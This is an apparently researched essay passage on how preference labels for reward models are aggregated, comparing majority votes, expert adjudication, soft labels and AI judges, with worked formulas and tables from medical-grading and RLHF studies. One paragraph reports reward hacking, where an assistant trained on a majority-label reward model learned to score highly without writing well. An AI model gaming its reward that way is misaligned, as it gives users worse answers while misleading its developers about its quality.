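Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared a vote with adjudication by the same people. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to the most severe. They first worked alone, then met and discussed every image they had disagreed on until all three agreed. Each of 1,813 images had two labels, the majority of the first grades and the adjudicated grade.

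The two labels matched on 1,700 of the 1,813 images, and the weighted kappa between them was 0.91. But of the 210 images with an adjudicated grade of moderate or worse, the majority vote had graded 25 (11.9%) as mild or none. Overall agreement was still high because 25 misses are few among 1,813 images. Similarly, a team that compares its votes with its reviewers' decisions may see excellent overall agreement even if the vote often misses dangerous answers, because dangerous answers are rare.

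Working alone, the specialists missed between 18% and 26% of the moderate-or-worse cases, and voting removed about half of those misses. Discussion then raised the grade on 97 images and lowered it on 16, which is consistent with specialists mostly pointing out signs of disease that the others had overlooked.

However, the study judged the vote against the adjudicated grade, so a "miss" is an image about which the specialists changed their minds. If one persuasive specialist had talked the other two into seeing damage that wasn't there, the study would have counted the vote as wrong.

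The specialists' changes make their decisions more believable. Three ophthalmologists had also graded the images, and their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these images and recorded the likely reasons. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 39, the dispute was over whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the camera lens, which can look like disease. People can point to a bulge or a speck of dust, just as they can point to the lentil bake's oven time.

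Some of the improvement came from clearer rules. The official definitions left grey areas between grades, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists had agreed on sharper boundaries. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some of them had been counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the study's standard allowed. A majority vote would have followed whichever rule two of the three specialists used. They noticed the difference only because they talked, and they then reassessed all the images it might have affected.

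Krause and colleagues also report that the adjudicated grades made improvements in their AI system easier to see. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the old system scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades, while the new one scored 0.986 against both. This fits Dorner and Hardt's argument about wrong labels, since cleaner labels should widen the gap between a worse system and a better one. But it is weak evidence, because the developers had tuned the new system on adjudicated images. For a team with a limited budget, it is more useful to know that the developers adjudicated only 3,737 images for tuning and used cheaper labels for the training set of about 1.7 million.

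### Would another panel reach the same decision?

One way to avoid judging a panel against its own labels is to compare them with a second panel's. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of three radiologists read each of about 1,100 chest X-rays. Each panel discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing for two rounds, then settled any that remained by majority vote. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels' labels agreed. They also tried recording a finding if at least one of the three radiologists had reported it.

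| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | Any one report counts | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Cloudy area | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement on everything. Discussion improved it much further for fractures and fluid, but little or not at all for the rest. These figures measure whether a second panel would produce the same label. Two panels can make the same mistake, but the measure's design doesn't favour discussion.

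Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some hadn't seen the break. Once one person pointed it out, the others nearly always accepted it, so recording a fracture whenever any one radiologist reported it worked as well as discussion and took no extra time. With fluid, they disagreed about how much was enough to count, and discussion brought their thresholds closer together. With cloudy areas, everyone could see the patch but they disagreed about what it was. Duggan and colleagues suggest that a majority vote may be enough here, or that finding the answer may require another kind of scan.

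The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but they sometimes reached opposite conclusions. On one X-ray, some radiologists in each panel saw a collapsed lung and others didn't. After discussion, one panel decided the lung had collapsed and the other decided it hadn't. A panel's consensus is therefore poor evidence that another panel would agree.

Arbitrators can disagree as much as the people whose disputes they settle. For *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* (2017), two of four arbitrators independently read each of 2,358 children's X-rays on which the first readers had differed. They disagreed on 1,214, just over half, though five possible conclusions left more room for disagreement than a choice between A and B. The arbitrators then discussed these images to reach final conclusions. If all four had been equally influential,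 each one's first reading would have matched about 25% of those conclusions. One arbitrator's matched 34% and another's 15%. The arbitrator who matched 34% may have been a better reader or just more persuasive.

### Missed errors and unreliable verdicts

Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbots' medical answers gives strong reasons both to use adjudicators and not to trust any single one. A typical first-round annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors that the completed review identified. A majority vote makes this worse. If each of three annotators has an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, at least two will notice it only 10% of the time. Checking every error that any of them reports would catch 49%. As with the fractures, one report should be enough to start a check.

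The adjudicators' own agreement was much less impressive than it looks:

| | Medical experts | Fact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that two people judged | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The medical experts found an error in about 89% of their verdicts. Two people who said "error" that often at random would agree 80% of the time, so the experts' 81% agreement is barely better than chance. They may well have been right that most of the disputed sections contained errors the first round had missed, but their verdicts are unreliable on any particular section and almost no help in picking out the few that were fine.

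The first round may have been less bad than it seems. The adjudicators knew that an earlier reviewer had reported a problem, and Cecil and Freedman didn't mix in sections known to be correct, so nobody can tell how often they would have "confirmed" an error that didn't exist. The adjudicators could also count a false citation as a minor error, whereas the first annotators were told not to check citations. But many of the missed errors were probably real and serious. Before reading any comments, the medical experts found an error in 65% of cases and called it major in 35%.

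Medical training did not make people better at catching errors in the first round. Medical professionals caught 12% of errors, students 22% and AI researchers 37%, judged against the medical experts' final verdicts. The groups judged different sections, so this isn't a clean comparison. A likely explanation is that the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. If so, requiring reviewers to check sources may catch more errors than choosing senior reviewers. It may also be cheaper, since the study paid its medical adjudicators $130 an hour and its fact checkers about $30.

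### Experts and crowdworkers on the same preference pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes the clearest comparison on actual preference pairs. It uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, to work out which label each group would have given. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. That figure must include milder disagreements, such as one expert preferring A and the other calling a tie, because Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on only 39% of MultiPref pairs, even with all four labellers. Still, a team that let one expert settle each pair would often get a different label by asking another.

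When two people in a group disagree, the result can depend on the rule chosen to break the tie. Jha avoided this by looking only at the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs, including 9.2% (about 265 pairs) on which the two groups named opposite winners. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because pairs on which people agree this readily are easier than average. In a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5%.

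Much of the 9.2% could be chance rather than mistakes that experts would correct, and the data don't show which group was right. Suppose experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, and each person picked the more popular answer 80% of the time. When the two people in each group agreed with each other, the two groups would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Measuring how much expertise matters would require comparing the difference between experts and crowdworkers with the difference between two groups of crowdworkers. MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair, too few to form two groups of two.

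Switching from crowd to expert labels did not change the ranking of the six AI models whose answers were in the dataset. A model's place depends on its win rate over thousands of comparisons, so a win lost on one pair can be offset by a win gained on another. The switch typically moved a win rate by only about two percentage points. The unchanged ranking was partly luck, since two of the models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change place.

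Differences between labellers that cancel out in a model's overall win rate can still affect a reward model, because it trains on the label for each pair and not on the totals. Suppose that crowdworkers prefer confident but wrong answers about mathematics, that experts prefer correct ones, and that the two groups also disagree about cooking. A model could have the same win rate under both sets of labels if its losses on one subject matched its gains on the other. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn to reward confident errors in mathematics, and nothing it learned about cooking would correct that. Random differences do less harm, because a reward model also averages over similar pairs. Jha only conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement and didn't train one to test this.

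Experts and crowds can agree more closely on narrower questions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, an expert who couldn't see the crowd's labels matched the majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.47). This suggests that the expert and the crowdworkers applied roughly the same standard and that the vote removed individual mistakes. A team can cheaply estimate how many labels a senior reviewer would change by running a blind check on a small sample like this.

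### Two people talking instead of one boss

A team can also get some of the benefits of adjudication without anyone senior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, built a benchmark for reward models that judge AI-edited images. Two experts looked at five edited versions of an image together and talked until they agreed on a ranking, in which ties were allowed. To test this approach, the researchers compared four experts working alone with four such pairs, and measured how often each matched the majority of all the available annotations:

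| What the experts judged | One expert alone | Two experts talking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit followed the instruction | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Whether the rest of the image stayed the same | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Overall quality | 95.3% | 97.1% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that one pair of experts can replace a larger pool. Their figures support this, but they support using a single expert almost as strongly. Discussion between the two added one to three points and took at least twice the labour. It helped most with unwanted changes elsewhere in the image, such as a slightly warped background, which one person can easily miss and another can point out.

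The majority isn't an independent standard either, because it came from the same pool of experts and may have included the rankings being tested. The study also had no group of two or three people who voted without talking, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from discussion or just from having more than one person judge.

### Errors, unclear rules and taste

The case for senior review is strongest when an answer may contain an error that someone can check. If one labeller reports the error, a reviewer can confirm it even if most labellers missed it. The reviewer needs time and a reliable source more than long experience. If labellers can easily see the error once they look, as with most of the pairs in *PlaylistEval*, a vote will usually find it for less money.

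When the guidelines are unclear, a reviewer's main advantage is the authority to settle on one rule. Labellers who apply different rules will keep disagreeing, and if each pair is decided by vote, its label will depend on who happened to judge it. A reviewer can choose one rule for all labellers, as the retina specialists did, and have the earlier labels corrected. This makes the labels consistent, even if the rule is debatable.

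On matters of taste, there is little reason to think that a senior reviewer's label is better than a majority vote. If reviewers' tastes are as varied as everyone else's, one reviewer's choice is no better a guide to what most people like than one voter's, so even a small vote is slightly better. A reviewer who settles hundreds of such pairs will produce more consistent labels than a changing group of voters, but the reward model will learn that one person's taste.

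## What does a reward model learn from each kind of label?

Suppose three labellers prefer the short answer about necklaces and one prefers the long one. The short answer wins under a majority vote, and it also wins if a senior reviewer reads everyone's reasons and sides with the three. The training data look the same in both cases, because voted and adjudicated labels are both hard labels, which don't record disagreement. A soft label would record the 75–25 split.

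### The loss for a divided vote

The loss for a soft label is the hard-label loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$, averaged over the votes. If $q$ is the share of labellers who preferred A and $d$ is the reward gap, $r_A - r_B$, then

$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

Here $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+\exp(-d))$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. Training moves the gap in whichever direction lowers the loss, which depends on the slope:

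$$L'(d) = -q(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-q)\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - q$$

The slope is zero when the predicted probability equals the share of votes. Solving for the gap gives

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap is therefore about 1.10 (ln 3) for a 3–1 vote, 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and zero for an even split.

A hard label sets $q$ to 1. The slope is then negative at every gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap is best for that pair. In practice, the other pairs and the end of training stop the gap from growing forever, but hard and soft labels can still move it in opposite directions. If the current gap is 2, the model predicts that 88% of people prefer the short answer. A hard label for the short answer then widens the gap, while a soft label of 75% narrows it by about the same amount.

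Training on each vote separately has nearly the same effect as training on a soft label, because the losses for a pair's four votes add up to four times its soft-label loss. But a pair with five votes counts for more than a pair with three, unless the team corrects for it.

A soft label based on four votes is a rough estimate. If the whole pool of labellers is evenly divided, four of them will split 3–1 half the time and all agree one time in eight. Over many similar pairs, these errors tend to cancel out.

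### How voting and escalation change the gap

A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so it can sometimes learn a split among labellers that no single label records. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer the short answer to questions like the one about necklaces, and the dataset contains thousands of such pairs. With one vote per pair, a quarter of the labels will favour the long answer, and the model can learn the correct gap of 1.10 even though every label is hard.

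Majority voting removes many of those dissenting labels. Escalation can remove or add them, depending on the reviewer's taste. The table assumes that labellers choose independently and that the model learns the gap that best fits its labels.

| How the team sets each label | Labels for the short answer | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, or every vote kept | 75% | 1.10 |
| Majority of three | 84% | 1.69 |
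| Majority of five | 90% | 2.16 |
| Majority of nine | 95% | 2.97 |
| Two votes; if they differ, a reviewer who always prefers short answers | 94% | 2.71 |
| Two votes; if they differ, a reviewer who always prefers long answers | 56% | 0.25 |

The more votes a team reduces to a single label, the more it exaggerates the preference. This helps when the minority has made a mistake. If 75% of labellers notice that the lentil bake takes too long, for example, the model should learn a wide gap. But the exaggeration is misleading if the minority just likes longer answers. The last row shows that one reviewer with a minority taste could almost erase the preference of three quarters of the labellers.

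This is arithmetic, not an experiment. None of the training studies discussed here compares voted with adjudicated labels for the same pairs. A study that did would label one set of contested pairs both ways, train two otherwise identical reward models, and test them on answers whose quality researchers could establish without voting or adjudication.

*How many labelers do you have?* proves a general version of the pattern for votes. A model trained on every vote recovers the true strength of a preference, while one trained on majority labels exaggerates it by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes. The proof assumes that all labellers apply the same standard and that the model uses the right formula for how preference strength affects people's choices.

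Majority labels have an advantage if the formula is wrong, for example because some labellers are careful and others are close to guessing. Going from one vote per item to nine then does little to reduce random error in a model trained on every vote, but with majority labels the variance of that error still falls to roughly a third. However, in the paper's experiments, on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models trained on majority labels made more classification errors and had less reliable confidence levels than models trained on every vote.

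### Do reward models recognise contested pairs?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, some on merged labels and some on every vote, then tried them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models assigned to the answer they favoured:

| Dataset and type of pair | Trained on merged labels | Trained on every vote |
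|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, labellers agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% |
| MultiPref, most labellers called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, labellers agreed on a winner | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, most labellers called it a tie | 67% | 63% |

Keeping every vote made the models less confident overall, as expected from the arithmetic above. But Zhang and colleagues found that they still favoured one answer about as firmly on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

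"About as firmly" is slightly too strong for at least one of their models, which learned to predict helpfulness scores from merged labels. Its average gap on contested pairs was 1.22 points, midway between 1.57 on agreed pairs and 0.86 on ties. On pairs where labellers had strong preferences in both directions, though, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap on agreed pairs than on ties.

Another way to test the models is to treat a small reward gap as a warning that labellers would disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every vote made almost no difference.

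A single score per answer makes this hard. A small gap can mean that nobody minds which answer wins, or that half the labellers love A and half love B. Distributional reward models avoid the problem by predicting a range of opinions about each answer. Zhang and colleagues built two:

- The first predicts an average score and a variance for each answer. From these it works out how many labellers should call the pair a tie, a slight win or a clear win, and training adjusts the predictions to match the votes. It flags a pair as contested when the averages are close and the variances are large.
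- The second predicts what share of labellers would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags answers that are likely to get both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | MultiPref: matches labellers' choices | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: matches labellers' choices | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
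| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share giving each score | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.16. It also predicted which answer people prefer at least as well, so the votes contained information that the Bradley–Terry models did not use.

However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 still ranks a contested pair below an uncontested one about a third of the time. The improvement also looks larger because the standard models did worse than chance. NVIDIA's Nemotron, a large public reward model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref because its reward gaps tended to be wider on contested pairs than on others. Treating wide gaps, rather than narrow ones, as the sign of disagreement would have raised its score to 0.600, almost as good as the purpose-built detector's.

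Such a detector could help choose which pairs should get more votes or go to a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on a public benchmark and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. But they didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it's unclear how much better than chance the detector did on this benchmark.

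### Do soft labels make a better reward model?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same datasets. As expected, soft labels produced smaller reward gaps. Their effect on accuracy was mixed. These are scores on RewardBench for models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters:

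| Parameters | Training data | Soft labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| 1 billion | HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| 1 billion | HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| 3 billion | MultiPref | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| 8 billion | MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| 8 billion | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% |

Soft labels did better in four of the seven comparisons, including both with the largest model. They more often improved the models' confidence levels. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The largest model trained on MultiPref scored 0.203 with soft labels and 0.244 with majority labels, and the latter is barely better than the 0.25 it would score by always answering "50%".

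These tests probably understate what soft labels can do. RewardBench has one right answer for every pair, so a model gets no credit for predicting that people would disagree. Fang and colleagues also dropped all evenly split pairs from the training data, and soft labels differ most from hard ones on those pairs.

They found a clearer benefit when they used the reward models to train a small assistant. With the majority-label model, the quality of the assistant's answers soon fell as it found ways to score highly without writing well, a problem known as reward hacking. They report no such rapid fall with the soft-label model. This makes sense if exaggerated gaps give the assistant more to gain from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But they tested only one small assistant, and another reward model judged its answers.

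Fang and colleagues mainly propose a better way to predict an average and a variance for each answer. Votes alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They added labels that rate each answer as poor, middling or good, and they prove that this is enough to determine both numbers. With these labels, the largest model trained on MultiPref scored between 80.7% and 83.1%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary soft-label model.

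It's hard to tell how much of that gain comes from modelling disagreement. The extra labels came from other AI models, which scored between 81.7% and 93.1% on the same test, so the new reward model may just have learned from those labels what a good answer looks like. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train an ordinary reward model on the same extra labels.

### Leaving out pairs with low agreement

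In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement and one chosen at random. The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate on unseen comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

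Choosing by agreement also affected which qualities the models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match:

| Quality of the summary | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Balanced range | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the facts in the source | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
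| Covers the important points | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Well organised | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

This fits the idea that people agree more easily about factual errors than about what matters in a text. A team that trained only on unanimous pairs might then get a reward model that detects false statements but is poor at judging relevance. But the evidence is fragile, because the balanced and random sets had factual accuracy scores of 0.35 and 0.69 even though both contained a range of agreement. If the choice of sample can make that much difference, the contrast between the balanced and high-agreement sets may also be partly due to chance.

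### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The most direct comparison of methods comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity of AI answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale. They combined the ratings in five ways and used each set of combined ratings to train seven language models to be less toxic.

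They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on accepted and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as Bradley–Terry but derives the scores from how likely the assistant is to write each answer. An AI judge then scored the toxicity of the new answers from 0 to 1.

| How they combined the ratings | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
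| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them and rounded to the nearest point | 0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also provided more training data. They don't give the size of each training set, but they collected 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating meant about three times as many labels as majority voting. People disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so the unanimous version would have had only about 260 answers to learn from. Its poor result may mostly reflect that small training set rather than the absence of disagreement.

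Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison, since each produces one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than voting did. The main reason may be that majority voting works badly with three people and a five-point scale. If the three ratings are 2, 3 and 5, for example, there is no most common rating, and in such cases the researchers chose one at random. That would also explain why voting did barely better than using one person's rating. A forced choice between A and B avoids this problem, so voting should work better on preference pairs.

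The results also don't establish Ali and colleagues' suggestion that preserving disagreement made the models safer. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides disagreement too (ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3). A simpler explanation is that an average uses information from all the raters, while a majority vote on a five-point scale often discards most of it. For preference pairs, this is a reason to keep the data on how strongly each labeller preferred an answer.

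### From a fair score to a one-sided assistant

Even a reward model that has learned a split correctly can produce an assistant that nearly always gives the majority's favourite answer. The only thing that limits this is the penalty for moving away from the assistant's original behaviour. Researchers call this the KL penalty and write its strength as $\beta$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out where this training ends up if there are two possible answers and a share $p$ of people prefer A:

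$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The left side gives the odds that the trained assistant gives answer A. The first term on the right gives the same odds before training, and the second is the reward gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divided by $\beta$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training multiplies the assistant's odds of giving A by people's odds of preferring A raised to a power between 10 and 100.

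Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer, the assistant starts out equally likely to write either, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the short answer become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained assistant writes it 98.3% of the time. With a 55–45 preference, it writes the short answer 88% of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' example, an 80–20 preference leads to the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

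Soft labels make little difference at this stage. Reducing the five votes per pair to a majority label first would have raised the 98.3% to 99.95%. How the assistant behaved before training can matter more. An assistant that originally wrote the short answer 5% of the time would end up writing it 75% of the time. Real training usually stops before reaching this theoretical end point, and real assistants choose among far more than two answers.

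Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed a similar process in *No Preference Left Behind*, where they used DPO to train two small language models on synthetic conversations that reflected survey answers from three countries. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured the most common opinions, while their scores for the least common ones started below those of the rejected answers and fell further. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that correctly favours an opinion held by 60% of people must score the opposing one lower. The mix of opinions the models expressed also moved further from the survey results, which is stronger evidence of the process.

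Both papers change the assistant's training instead of the labels. Yao and colleagues train the assistant to choose an opinion first, in proportion to how many people in the group hold it, and then write an answer that expresses it. This brought the mix of opinions in its answers closer to the survey results, but the method requires a list of the possible opinions and how common each one is.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the assistant close to its starting behaviour and one that rewards variety. At one setting, the assistant's answers match the split in people's preferences. They found that a setting between this one and ordinary training worked best, because too much variety lowered quality. They suggest that some disagreement in the data is noise, and that exaggerating the majority preference helps remove it.

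Matching the split also makes answers less likely to suit users. If 60% of them want short answers and the assistant writes short answers a random 60% of the time, each answer has a 52% chance of being the length its reader wanted (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always writing short answers would raise that to 60%. Doing better than that would require information about which length each user prefers.

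## Can an AI model settle the disagreement instead?

A team could ask an AI model to find the pairs that need human review, to vote alongside the labellers, or to make the final decision. The main attraction is the lower cost. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) had three AI models label the opinions in customer reviews and a further step settle the differences, for 2 to 4 cents per sentence in total. They put the cost of one crowdworker's label at about 55 cents.

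The case for AI is strongest when it only chooses which pairs people should judge.

### Finding the pairs that need a person

In *Hybrid Preferences*, the paper that introduced MultiPref, Miranda and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method for deciding which pairs go to people and which to an AI model. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and assigns the pairs using those predictions. By this standard, a human label is worth buying if it improves the reward model, whether or not labellers would disagree about the pair. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that the *Hybrid Preferences* experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, and left open whether the method's benefit extends to training an assistant.

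Later methods look for AI labels that are probably wrong. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), an AI model labels every pair and a reward model trains on the results. The method then ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the AI model's chosen answer than the other answer. Labels near the bottom conflict with the pattern in the rest. The method reverses the lowest-ranked labels, sends the next group to people, retrains the reward model and repeats. On Anthropic's public preference data and OpenAI's summary data, it matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels already in the datasets, so the method can also reproduce mistakes in those labels.

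Ding and colleagues compare AI models with one another. Suppose the model that supplies the labels gives A a probability $p$ of being preferred, and three other models give it an average probability $m$. If $m$ is right, the expected squared error of the label is

$$s = m(1-p)^2 + (1-m)p^2$$

If the labelling model gives 90% and the others average 50%, $s$ is 0.41. If the others also give 90%, it is only 0.09. An undecided labelling model scores 0.25 regardless of the others' predictions, so the method gives a confident label that other models disagree with higher priority for checking than an uncertain one. It can also give priority to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, Ding and colleagues recovered 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between assistants trained only on AI labels and assistants trained only on true labels. But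 the test used invented personas with synthetic preferences, which real labellers may not resemble.

These methods can miss errors that the models make consistently. If all four models confidently prefer the same false answer, $s$ stays low and nobody checks the pair. If an AI labeller always favours long answers, the reward model in *RLTHF* will learn that bias, and the affected labels will look correct. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

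*Skywork-Reward-V2* reduces this problem by testing its reward model against labels that people have checked. Its first stage ran for eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A reward model trains on AI labels and then judges the human-checked pairs.
2. For each pair it gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar pairs in a pool of unchecked data. For a pair it gets right with 90% confidence, the system finds only one.
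3. AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions.

A second stage involved no people. The system kept each existing label that matched the reward model's preference and sent the other pairs to the AI judges.

Most of the improvement came from human checking. In a test of the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them without examples.

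A separate experiment varied what the people had to work with:

| What the human checkers could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own, so the 0.4-point difference may not be a real effect. The 3.2-point difference is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that people added most of their value when they had the means to check an answer. Those means included AI models, but annotators had to make the final judgement themselves.

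None of this shows that AI models can find the pairs that would divide people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no overlap between the items ambiguous to students and those ambiguous to small language models. Stronger models may do better, but until a team has tested its own model, a second human vote is the safer way to find contested pairs.

### An AI judge as one more voter

When two labellers disagree, an AI judge could cast the deciding vote. The label would then depend on whose opinions the judge tends to share. Jha tested this by giving three openly available models samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The middle columns below cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times:

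| AI judge | Matched the crowd majority | Matched the expert majority | Gap | Reversed its choice when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. For the first judge the gap was seven points, so a developer could report higher agreement with "humans" by hiring crowdworkers, who are cheaper, instead of experts. The match rates look low partly because a label could be a tie and the two people in each group often disagreed.

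The lean towards the crowd is less certain than it looks in the table. When Jha included the pairs on which judges had contradicted themselves, the gaps shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many pairs had also been inconclusive. Jha first thought that noise in the judges' verdicts was hiding a larger effect, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge had the smallest gap. The judges may instead have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their own preference training, but Jha couldn't check this because the origin of that training data is unknown.

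The reversals are a bigger problem for a team that wants a deciding vote. If swapping the answers changes the verdict, the vote reflects the order in which they were shown. The team can run the judge on both orders and discard any verdicts that change, but it would then have no vote from the first judge on almost half the pairs.

Even the format of the reply can change an AI judge's verdict. Jha asked one judge to give its rating either as a bare number or inside a short piece of structured text, and kept everything else the same. The two ratings matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Changing the format moved 146 verdicts from A to B and three from B to A, so a team that chose one format without testing it could put the same bias into thousands of labels.

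### AI models as adjudicators

An adjudicator has more information than a voter because it sees what the others decided. Negi and colleagues had three AI models extract opinions from reviews of laptops and restaurants. Some tasks required triplets, such as "lobster ravioli, salty, negative". Harder tasks required quadruples, which add a category such as food quality. The model that had done best on a small development set then read each review and all three sets of labels and wrote a final set. Negi and colleagues compared these final labels with the results of three voting methods, and scored them all against human labels.

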